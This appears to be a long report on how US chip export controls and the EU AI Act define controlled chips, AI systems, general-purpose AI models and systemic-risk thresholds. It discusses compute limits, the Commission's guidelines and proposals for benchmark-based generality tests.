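At the lighter level, an exporter could often notify the bureau before shipping to China instead of applying for a licence. Chips that a company neither designed nor marketed for data centres were exempt below a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, exceeds that limit with a TPP of about 5,285, and the company produced a slower version for China.

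The new limits also depend partly on a chip's design again, since they apply to chips with "one or more digital processing units". In 2022 the rules had a separate paragraph for analog units, but the bureau deleted it in 2023. A fast chip that computed entirely with analog signals might therefore not be covered.

Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the 2023 limits. The table compares it with the earlier chips.

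| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

The H20 fell 32 points of TPP below the lighter level. It has less than half the arithmetic speed of the A100 but reads its memory about twice as fast, at 4,000 gigabytes per second. Faster memory helps when a language model is answering questions, because the chip has to reread the model's parameters from memory for each new token. TPP is a reasonable proxy for a chip's usefulness in training but a poorer one for its usefulness in inference.

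### Memory and remote access

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, two properties that the 2023 limits did not cover. That summer the government agreed to grant licences.

Memory speed became part of the published criteria in January 2026. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), officials began to judge licence applications for certain chips bound for China case by case, instead of presuming that they would refuse them. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Among other conditions, shipments of the chip to China cannot exceed half of those to US customers, and an independent US laboratory must test the chip's performance.

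The rule gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of qualifying chips. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, and the United States appears to have set the limit just above it. The H200's TPP, about 15,800, is more than three times the level at which the stricter controls begin. Both chips remain controlled, and the United States changed its policy on selling them without changing the definition of a controlled chip.

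All these limits applied to individual chips or computers, but a Chinese company could also rent computing power in another country. A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence to supply controlled chips if the exporter knows they will be used in a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The total covers linked data centres that share work as a unified whole, whereas in 2006 a thousand servers on an ordinary network counted as only one server.

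Twelve million TPP equals about 760 H200s. Running at 16-bit precision and 40% of peak speed, they could train the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model described at the start of this report in about eight months. The limit applies to computing speed, whereas some laws set limits on training compute.

The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), calls the hardware "super intelligence" chips. The new name doesn't affect which chips need a licence, because that depends on the performance limits. A rule that relied on the term would have had to define it.

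### Why the design categories lasted

Entry 4A004 has probably lasted because it had so little effect on what companies sold. Nvidia had no reason to redesign a chip to avoid being a "neural computer", so officials had no workaround to close. The speed limits affected products that companies wanted to sell, and those companies soon found what the formulas left out. The limits were therefore revised often partly because they mattered, and the long life of the design categories is poor evidence that they worked.

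How often a limit has to change also depends on its purpose. Officials raised the MTOPS limits as faster computers became widely available, because they saw little point in restricting what anyone could buy. The limit of 4,800 has stayed the same since 2022, even though the leading chips are now several times faster, because its purpose is to restrict China's access to computing power rather than track the market. If it stays fixed, a growing number of ordinary products will reach it, as the RTX 4090 already has.

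## The EU definition of an AI system

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed what became the EU's AI Act. Its definition of AI relied on a list of techniques, much as entry 4A004 relies on a list of designs. But the Commission's list covered software that companies already sold in large numbers, so businesses and lawyers soon disputed it.

Under the proposed Article 3(1), software had to meet two conditions to count as an AI system. Its developers must have used at least one technique from Annex I, and it must be able to generate outputs "such as content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people had set. Annex I, headed *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches*, listed three groups:

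- Machine learning, including deep learning.
- Logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems, which draw conclusions from facts and rules that human specialists supply.
- Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (which updates probabilities as evidence arrives), and search and optimisation methods.

The Commission planned to keep this list up to date through delegated acts, according to the proposal's recitals, or explanatory preamble (reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*). Parliament and the member states can block a delegated act, but it doesn't require a new law, so the Commission could have added a technique fairly quickly. Salvatore Scalzo of the Commission said in a presentation that the definition should cover techniques "not yet known/developed". But a product that used a wholly new technique would have stayed outside the law until the Commission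 amended the annex, though this might rarely have happened because the three groups were so wide.

Whoever could amend the list could also extend the law. Jean-Paul Garraud, a member of the European Parliament, proposed that the list be changed only through the ordinary legislative procedure, according to Parltrack's *183 Amendments of Jean-Paul GARRAUD related to 2021/0106(COD)*. That would have kept the decision with elected legislators but made the list slower to update.

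### The dispute over breadth

Most objections concerned the third group, because ordinary businesses have used statistics and optimisation for decades. KI Bundesverband, a German AI association, and six similar bodies from other countries complained that "almost any existing and future software" could count as AI. In *How VADER is your AI?*, Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues (2024) objected that the proposal covered all of optimisation, much of which belongs to mathematics. Software that used an old formula to find a delivery company's cheapest route would have met the technique condition.

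In Oxford Law Blogs' *AI or More?*, Raimond Dufour and three co-authors argued that the definition was broad enough to cover calculators and decision trees. They proposed dropping the reference to AI, renaming the law the "Technology Regulation" and applying it to all technology according to risk, including techniques not yet invented.

Renda and Engler (2023), in *What's in a Name?*, defend a broad definition of AI because simple methods can do comparable harm. Even the most basic automated process can lead to a bad decision if someone's records contain a mistake, and researchers have found racial and gender bias in computer programs going back to the 1970s. If nobody explains the decision, a linear regression is as opaque to the person affected as a neural network. O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, gives the example of the algorithm that UK regulators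 used to set school grades in 2020, after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. It used decades-old statistical methods but raised the same concerns about bias as modern AI, and senior civil servants resigned over it.

Renda and Engler also warned that a narrow definition would be easy to evade. If the law covered only machine learning, a developer could train a model and then translate it into step-by-step code. They answered the charge of over-regulation by arguing that the definition was only the first filter. The Act would place its main requirements on systems with high-risk uses, which the Commission expected to be less than 10% of the total.

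That reply addresses much of the worry about cost, but less of the worry about legal certainty. Renda and Engler argued that a broad definition would increase certainty, because many products mix machine learning with hand-written rules and a narrow law might apply to only part of them. Their argument is persuasive for mixed products, but a broad definition also has uncertain cases. These lie between statistics and ordinary calculation, and far more software falls there than near the boundary of a narrow definition.

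### The Council's narrower text

Member state governments, which negotiate in the Council, wanted to exclude ordinary software. Their first compromise, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), required a system to use "learning, reasoning or modelling" to work out how to achieve its objectives. It kept the list in Annex I and required the Commission to consider every 24 months whether it needed changes.

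A year later the governments removed the annex and limited the definition to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches (Council of the European Union, 2022, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*). WSGR Data Advisor reported that a system also had to "infer" how to reach its objectives and operate with "elements of autonomy". A program that only followed rules "defined solely by natural persons" did not qualify. Ministers adopted the text on 6 December 2022 (Pingen, 2023, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*).

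The Council dropped statistics as a separate group, but the change was smaller than it looked. A new recital gave logistic regression, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation as examples of machine learning, which moved most of the statistics group into the machine learning group.

The new text was also less flexible. The Commission could use implementing acts, which committees of national officials supervise, to specify and update techniques within the two remaining groups, but it could not add a third. Renda and Engler objected that if AI developers adopted an approach outside both groups, the EU would have to amend the Act itself, which could take years.

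### How the OECD's definition missed content

The final Act uses neither list in its definition. Its wording comes largely from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which had described AI by its behaviour since 2019. The OECD's original definition depended on a list of outputs rather than on any technique. It covered machines that could "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people had set.

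That list went out of date within a few years. O'Shaughnessy pointed out in October 2022 that it arguably excluded systems that generate content, such as artworks and deepfakes. The Commission had avoided the problem by adding "content" to the list in its 2021 proposal, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The omission could be defended because a language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, so a lawyer could call its text a series of predictions. The Commission later acknowledged that, in technical terms, content can be understood as predictions. But few readers of an AI-written story would think of it as a prediction, and a legal definition that relies on the technical view is harder for non-experts to apply.

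The OECD approved a new definition on 8 November 2023, according to CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence*. The tracked changes in The Living Library show that the OECD added "content" to the list of outputs and put "outputs such as" before it. This turned the closed list of 2019 into a set of examples, so the definition can cover kinds of output that nobody has thought of yet. The OECD also removed the requirement that people define a system's objectives, and added that the system "infers" how to generate its outputs.

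Fixing the definition took more than four years, although the fix needed only a few words. Definitions that name particular capabilities can therefore become outdated, just as lists of techniques can. O'Shaughnessy expected capability definitions to become outdated quickly unless lawmakers aimed them at very specific problems.

### The seven elements of Article 3(1)

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its definition of an AI system began to apply on 2 February 2025. The European Commission approved draft guidelines on the definition four days later and adopted the final version in July. The table summarises how its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret each element.

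| Element of the definition | The Commission's interpretation |
|---|---|
| Machine-based | Any hardware and software that computes, including quantum computers and biological systems |
| Designed for varying levels of autonomy | Some independence from human control, so a fully manual system does not qualify |
| May adapt after deployment | Optional, because of the word "may" |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | Goals in the code, or goals that people can deduce from the system's behaviour |
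| Infers how to generate outputs | The product of machine learning or of logic- and knowledge-based methods |
| Outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Four broad categories that differ in how much they involve people |
| Can influence physical or virtual environments | An active effect on anything from a robot arm to a flow of data |

Ordinary software can meet most of these conditions. A payroll program runs on a machine, has an objective and produces outputs with real effects. The definition therefore depends heavily on the word "infers" to distinguish AI systems from such software, and the Commission calls the ability to infer an indispensable condition.

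Engineers usually say that a model performs inference when someone uses it. The Commission interprets the word more broadly and applies "infers how to generate outputs" mainly to the phase when developers build the system. It relies on recital 12 of the Act, which lists machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches among the techniques that make inference possible. These were the first two groups in the old Annex I. The definition itself no longer lists techniques, but the meaning of "infers", its most important word, still depends on them. The Commission concludes that a system's classification should depend on its "specific architecture and functionality".

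### The methods that the guidelines exclude

The Commission then excludes four kinds of system, some of which can infer in a narrow sense:

- Systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation. The examples include linear and logistic regression, and machine learning that approximates cloud physics within a conventional weather model.
- Basic data processing, such as sorting a database, using an ordinary spreadsheet or drawing a sales chart.
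- Classical heuristics, which are practical rules for finding a good answer without checking every possibility.
- Simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature to forecast tomorrow's.

*The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a commentary by lawyers in Data Protection Report, found no obvious logic behind the draft's examples of what is in and out of scope. For example, the Commission excludes a chess program that uses minimax, a method that looks ahead through possible moves, assuming each player will choose the best one. But it also lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that count as AI, and minimax is a search method. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied mainly on this kind of search, so it might not count as AI under the guidelines.

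The Commission's reasons are also inconsistent. It suggests that long-established use may indicate that a method is only basic data processing. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that a method's age should be irrelevant. Age is a poor test, since banks were using neural networks to read cheques in the 1990s. If the Commission applied it consistently, today's language models would eventually no longer count as AI, even if they hadn't changed.

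The Commission excludes simple prediction systems whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if they technically use machine learning. Read literally, this excludes a large neural network that forecasts a shop's sales no better than an average would, but includes the same network once it does better. Technique, age and performance can therefore all affect whether a system counts as AI, and the Commission doesn't explain which matters most when they conflict.

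The European Commission can revise the guidelines more easily than it could have amended Annex I, and it intends to update them as new cases arise, according to its *Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation. A court could disagree with an exclusion that a company relies on, whereas an amended annex would have given the company a firmer answer.

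### Four systems under three versions of the text

The table applies the three versions to four systems. Most entries are interpretations of the text. The exceptions are expert systems, which Annex I, the Council's recitals and the Commission's guidelines all name, and logistic regression in the Council's version, where a recital names it.

| System | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Final Act and guidelines |
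|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression that assesses loan applicants | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Expert system for medical diagnosis | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spiking chip that runs a trained network | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Brain emulation copied directly from a scan | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |

**Logistic regression.** This method turns a weighted sum of facts into a probability. Suppose a bank uses records of past loans to find the best weights for predicting default, and obtains:

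s = −2 + 3 × (debt ÷ income) + 0.5 × (missed payments)

probability of default = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ)

For an applicant whose debt is 40% of annual income and who has missed one payment, s is −0.3 and the probability is about 43%. The bank's computer derived the weights from data, which is how recital 12 describes inference. But according to *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025), the guidelines list logistic regression among the excluded methods, as the financial sector had requested.

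ICCL argues that the exclusion covers regression only when engineers use it to improve optimisation. The guidelines distinguish making a system compute more efficiently from adjusting the model it uses to make decisions, and a loan model falls into the second category. ICCL's reading of the Act is the better one, because the bank's model learns from data and directly affects people. But the guidelines are unclear enough that a bank could argue its model is excluded.

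The answer also depends on where the weights came from. If an experienced loan officer had chosen −2, 3 and 0.5 by judgement, the program would make the same decisions but follow rules that only people had defined, so it would be outside the Act. An inspector could not tell the two programs apart without records of how the bank made them. Renda and Engler's warning about translating a trained model into code therefore still applies, although a developer who did this would not escape the Act if the regulator could prove that the rules came from training.

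The classification has practical consequences because only an AI system can be a high-risk AI system (datalawgy, *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*). The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as access to essential services until 2 December 2027 (Arthur Cox, *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*), so banks and regulators have until then to settle the question.

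The Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, even though human specialists supplied their knowledge. Such a system combines many rules to reach a conclusion about a patient its programmers never considered, whereas a payroll program carries out steps its programmers wrote. This distinction is hard to apply to a program with only a few rules. The guidelines also refer to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining what makes them different.

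A spiking network trained to recognise hand gestures and run on a neuromorphic chip like Intel's Loihi 2 is an AI system under the final Act, because the network learned from data and the type of hardware doesn't matter. The 2021 proposal defined AI as "software", which left some doubt about a device whose learning took place in its circuits. The final Act's term "machine-based" removes that doubt. A blank chip is only a component, because it has no objective and produces no predictions. The US export entry, by contrast, classifies the hardware regardless of what the buyer runs on it.

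Neither the Act nor the guidelines mention whole brain emulation. An emulation of a person would run on a machine, act independently and affect its surroundings. It would have been a poor fit for the 2021 draft's requirement of human-defined objectives, because the emulated person would have their own aims. The final Act also allows implicit objectives, which observers can deduce from behaviour.

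Whether the emulation "infers" may depend on how engineers build it. If they use machine learning to fit its connection strengths to recorded brain activity, it qualifies easily. If they copy every connection from a scan, they use neither machine learning nor a logic- and knowledge-based approach in the usual sense, and the Commission's focus on the building phase counts against including it.

There are also two good arguments for counting a working emulation of a person as an AI system. Recital 12 says that the relevant techniques "include" the two approaches, so the list may be open. It also distinguishes AI from basic data processing by "learning, reasoning or modelling", and the emulation would learn and reason. A court would probably include the emulation, since the recital's main purpose is to exclude simple software and nobody would have written the emulation's rules by hand.

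If an emulation counted as an AI system, the company that made it would be its "provider", because the AI Act regulates AI systems as products. If an employer used the emulation to choose between job applicants, a high-risk use, the Act would require humans to oversee its work. The definition has no exception for a system that might have a person's interests or rights. Legislators would have to decide separately whether an emulation is legally a person.

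## The EU definition of a general-purpose AI model

Once software counts as an AI system under Article 3(1) of the AI Act, its developer's duties depend mostly on what people will use it for. The rules are strict for a program that screens job applicants and light for one that recommends films. This approach does not suit a language model that can do both tasks and thousands of others. Legislators therefore created separate duties for developers of "general-purpose AI models", a term that Article 3(63) defines.

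A model qualifies if it "displays significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can form part of many other products. How the developer puts it on the market does not matter. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

The conditions about generality and tasks concern what the model can do. The definition also mentions a training method, "self-supervision at scale", in which a model learns from data that supply their own answers, for example by predicting the next word of a text and then checking the actual word. Because this phrase follows "including where", it is an illustration and not a condition. A model that learned entirely by trial and error in simulated worlds could also qualify.

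The recitals give more weight to how a model is built. Under recital 98, a model "should be considered to display significant generality" if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. Recital 99 describes large generative models as a typical example of a general-purpose AI model.

### Earlier drafts and the problem of counting tasks

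The Council's December 2022 definition of a "general purpose AI system" required the provider to intend the system "to perform generally applicable functions such as image and speech recognition". Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, thought that this might cover even linear regression. They cite a survey in which 45% of EU start-ups said their systems were general-purpose and 13% were not sure.

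The European Parliament's position of June 2023 defined a "foundation model" as a model trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. In the final Act, legislators kept the range of tasks, dropped the requirement that the model be designed for general output, and made the training method an example rather than a condition.

But they did not specify what makes two tasks "distinct". Uuk and colleagues had compared four ways to make such a definition workable while the Act was still being negotiated.

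The simplest way to measure generality is to count the tasks a system can do. One proposal set the minimum at about ten tasks from an official EU list, but no such list existed. O\*NET, a database of occupations, has one list of 19,500 tasks and another of about 300 broader activities. The longer list treats recommending economic policies and advising on economic policies as separate tasks. A minimum of ten tasks would therefore mean little until officials chose a list.

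Regulators could also require a model to reach a minimum score on benchmarks to count as general-purpose. This would help exclude a basic autocomplete program, which could in theory write a complex report but would write a bad one. The usual risk is that developers deliberately score badly to stay below the threshold.

Regulators could also examine how easily a system adapts to new tasks from a few examples or instructions. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, customised the language model GPT-3 solely for the game, but players found prompts that let them use its other abilities. This suggests that a provider's stated purpose is a poor guide to a model's generality.

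The last approach looks for emergence, the appearance of new abilities as developers increase a model's size, data or compute. Uuk and colleagues considered emergence good evidence of generality, but its absence proves little, and regulators cannot always tell in advance which systems will show it. They suggested that passing an agreed threshold on any of the four measures should be enough, but did not propose the thresholds.

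### The 10^23 criterion

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain the definition to companies using an "indicative criterion" based on training compute and type of output. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose this criterion after concluding that it could not feasibly list the capabilities and tasks that a model must have.

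The Commission treats text, computer code and speech as language. It gives language special weight because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Models that generate images or video usually have a narrower range of uses, but the Commission considers their output flexible enough for many distinct tasks.

The 10^23 figure is meant to match recital 98, since developers use roughly that much compute to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, the Commission first proposed 10^22. It raised the figure after deciding that several of its smaller example models, which universities and non-profits had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative.

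Even so, the criterion and the recital can give different results. One of the eight reference models in the guidelines has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train on 3.3 trillion tokens. Another has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The recital supports counting the larger model as general-purpose, but only the smaller one meets the criterion.

The threshold is low by the standards of leading developers. The 4,000 chips that would train the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model in 46 days could perform 10^23 FLOP in about 17 hours. Around the time the guidelines appeared, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be above it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

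The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the criterion as "not an absolute rule", and the guidelines give eight examples of specialised models that are not general-purpose despite using 10^24 FLOP. Two of them, one that plays chess or video games and one that models weather or physical systems, fail the criterion because they generate neither language nor pictures from text. The other six transcribe speech, read text aloud, sharpen images, repair damaged images, compose songs and make sound effects. The Commission treats them as meeting the criterion but excludes them because each can do only a narrow set of tasks competently.

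The two image examples show how easily the criterion can confuse people. Read literally, the criterion excludes a program that sharpens photographs, because it refers to making images from text and the program starts from an image. The Commission nevertheless treats the program as meeting the criterion. This mistake does not affect the result, because the program is too narrow to qualify as a general-purpose AI model anyway.

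A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can also be general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it has the required abilities. This keeps the definition from becoming outdated as training methods improve, but it also weakens the main advantage of a numerical threshold. If developers learn to make broadly capable models with much less compute, more of them will have to judge for themselves whether a model has "significant generality". The Commission chose compute partly to spare smaller companies from having to make that judgment.

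Since 2 August 2025, developers of models that meet the definition have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

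*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that a company may have these duties even if it never sells its model. The European Commission considers a model to be on the market if its developer uses it internally for work that is essential to a service for others or that affects the rights of people in the EU.

The criterion appears to be unchanged. Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on the subject to 18 July 2026, but the Commission's document is dated 18 July 2025, so 2026 is probably an error. Like the guidelines on the definition of an AI system, these guidelines are not binding, and the Commission can revise them without new legislation.

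### ESM3 and generality within one field

ESM3, a family of protein models from EvolutionaryScale, is harder to classify than a chess program. A scientist supplies part of the information about a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and biological function, and the model fills in the rest. It can therefore predict the shape of a known protein or propose a new one for a particular role.

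*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the EU should regulate ESM3 as such a model. It concludes, however, that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present, largely because of how the Commission interprets the definition.

They give ESM3's training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, more than ten times the Commission's figure. But they attribute this to the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens, and the standard formula gives a much lower result:

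6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The higher figure almost certainly belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. That version passes the compute part of the criterion. The smallest version fails it, although it is the one that anyone can download and that most concerns Qureshi and colleagues. Users can access the larger versions only through an online service with safety filters.

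Neither version meets the language criterion. Scientists write protein sequences as strings of letters, but nobody can use them to converse or explain an argument, and the Commission chose language because it allows both.

Qureshi and colleagues argue for including ESM3 because the Act does not specify whether a model can be general within a single field. ESM3 can generate protein sequences, predict structures, find a sequence that fits a given structure, label a protein's functions and refine a design over several rounds. It can switch between these tasks with little retraining, and other software can use its results. Even its smallest version has more than one billion parameters, the figure given in recital 98.

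On systemic risk, they point out that recital 110 mentions models that make it easier to develop weapons. Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk, gives biological sequences as an example of an input or output type. They divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing the agent and turning it into a weapon. They think the Commission could interpret "generality" broadly and designate ESM3, even though its training compute is below the 10^25 FLOP at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

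The best reply is that a model can be dangerous without being general. All of ESM3's tasks concern proteins. If they count as a wide range, then forecasting rain, wind and storms arguably does too, yet the Commission expressly excludes models trained specifically for weather. Annex XIII does not settle the question because it applies only to models that are already general-purpose. Its reference to biological sequences could cover a language model that also handles proteins.

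The evidence of danger is also uncertain. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and untested empirically. They also cite Peppin and colleagues (2025), who consider current biological tools unlikely to add much to real-world risk.

The reply is convincing as an interpretation of the Act, but if ESM3 does help people make biological weapons, the definition excludes it for a reason unrelated to that danger. Qureshi and colleagues suggest several remedies, including a test in the guidelines for generality within a field, an amendment allowing the Commission to designate dangerous models that are not general-purpose, and export controls on biological models. A wider reading of "general-purpose" would be the quickest remedy, but it could cover many harmless specialist models. An amendment or an export rule could address biological risk directly, in line with Schuett's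 approach to legal definitions.

### A definition based on measured abilities

The Commission has said that it may use benchmarks to identify general-purpose models in future. Its Joint Research Centre has published one possible method, by outside experts who do not speak for the Commission. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, start from a list of 14 abilities, inspired partly by the same theory of human intelligence that Hendrycks and colleagues used to define AGI. They select four domains as the most relevant:

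- Attention and search, which means finding the relevant information.
- Comprehension and compositional expression, which means understanding and expressing ideas.
- Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, which includes generalising from examples and learning from instructions.
- Quantitative and logical reasoning.

They omit abilities such as physical movement, since many demanding tasks do not require it. To measure the four domains they recommend a procedure called ADeLe, short for Annotated Demand Levels:

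1. A language model follows written rubrics to rate how much each test question demands of each ability. The existing collection has more than 16,000 questions.
2. Evaluators give the questions to the model they want to assess.
3. For each ability and level of demand, they calculate the share of questions the model gets right. They leave out questions that demand more of some other ability.
4. The model's score for an ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

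The exclusion in the third step keeps the scores for different abilities separate. If a model correctly reads a long legal problem but gets the difficult arithmetic wrong, the error does not lower its comprehension score. Evaluators can also replace a saturated benchmark with harder questions and keep the same scale.

Burden and colleagues propose calibrating the scale against people, so that one person in 10 could answer a level 1 question and one in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question. Checking a level 5 question directly would require about 100,000 people, so researchers would have to extrapolate from easier questions.

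Regulators would then have to combine the four scores. Suppose a model scores 5 in three domains and 1 in the fourth:

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (5 + 5 + 5 + 1) ÷ 4 | 4.0 |
| Geometric mean | (5 × 5 × 5 × 1)^(1/4) | 3.3 |
| Harmonic mean | 4 ÷ (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/5 + 1/1) | 2.5 |

With a threshold of 4, this model would be general-purpose only if regulators used the arithmetic mean. It would also qualify under a rule that required a score of 4 in any three domains. For the language models that Burden and colleagues examined, the choice of average made little difference because their abilities were fairly balanced. The threshold mattered much more, as these arithmetic means show:

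| Model | Score | Passes at 3.5 | Passes at 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3.68 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes |

Burden and colleagues do not recommend a fixed threshold, but they write that 4.0 seems to capture the models that people intuitively regard as general-purpose. They give GPT-4o as an example, although it scores 3.90 in their results. A threshold of 4.0 would also exclude Llama 3.1 405B, whose training used about 380 times the compute that the Commission's criterion requires. A model with 14 billion parameters would qualify because DeepSeek trained it to imitate the answers of R1, a much larger reasoning model.

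These results support the complaint that compute is a crude proxy for ability. But the scores measure how difficult a question a model can answer, whereas Article 3(63) defines general-purpose models by how many different tasks they can perform competently. GPT-4o could translate, summarise, write code and discuss law, so it was general-purpose in the ordinary sense even if it failed the hardest reasoning questions. A score threshold that excludes it is better suited to identifying advanced models than general ones.

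Burden and colleagues' method would probably not classify ESM3 as a general-purpose AI model either. It first excludes any model that cannot receive instructions for flexible tasks. The instructions may be examples instead of words, but a user of ESM3 can only ask for something about a protein.

### When a modified model brings new duties

Many companies adapt an existing model instead of training their own, and the Act does not specify when they become responsible for the result. The European Commission considers a company the provider of a model it has modified only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

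The imagined 70-billion-parameter model took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the limit would be a third of that, 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is enough to train it on another 5 trillion tokens. A hospital that trained it further on a billion tokens of medical text would use only 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, about one fifteen-thousandth of the original amount. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the limit. A company that exceeds it has to document only its changes and the new data.

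The Commission used a fraction instead of a fixed amount because the same additional data require more compute on a larger model. If a company neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original developer used, the limit becomes a third of 10^23 FLOP, or a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. For the imagined model, assuming it does not have systemic risk, the limit would fall from 2.1 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the company would reach it after about 79 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion.

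The rule also depends on who changes the model. The Commission treats everything the original developer does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, but an outside company that did the same work could become the provider of a modified model.

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, argue that there is no objective point at which a modified model becomes a new one. They propose measuring how much the model's behaviour has changed, by comparing either ability scores or answers to individual questions. Compute could serve as a more easily measured proxy if experiments showed that it predicted those changes. They do not set a threshold.

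Behaviour is closer than compute to what the Commission says it cares about. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a developer fine-tuning a model to be highly proficient in knowledge of biological or chemical weapons. This could greatly change the model's risks while using far less than a third of the original compute. The change would fall below the one-third threshold, but the threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still find the change significant.

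### Separating the model from the system

The Act defines an AI system but not an AI model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of its architecture and trained parameters, and that a system adds other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. By this definition, fine-tuning changes the model, but adding a search engine changes only the system.

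The distinction can determine who is responsible for harm. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, were convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the developer of the underlying model because it found that components they added had drawn out the obscene responses.

The boundary also affects whether a model appears general. A calculator can make up for poor arithmetic, and web search can supply facts that a model never learned. If a company connects a language model to ESM3, the combined system can both discuss history and design proteins, although neither model has changed. The connection does not affect the compute criterion, which counts only training. But ability test results depend on which tools the evaluators allow, so Burden and colleagues recommend specifying the tools in advance and giving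 every model the same ones.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, the language model's developer would normally have the duties for general-purpose models, and the company selling the combined product would have the duties for AI systems. If the developer had clearly prohibited using its model in the EU and the company sold the product there anyway, the company would also become the model's provider.

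## The EU presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations

A company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market usually has to document it. If the model also poses "systemic risk", the company must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Article 51 of the AI Act assigns models to this stricter class based on what they can do, but it presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

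### From presumption to classification

The test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under the EU AI Act, companies and the European Commission apply it as follows:

1. The company adds up the model's training compute. If the total is above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities.
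2. The company notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it.
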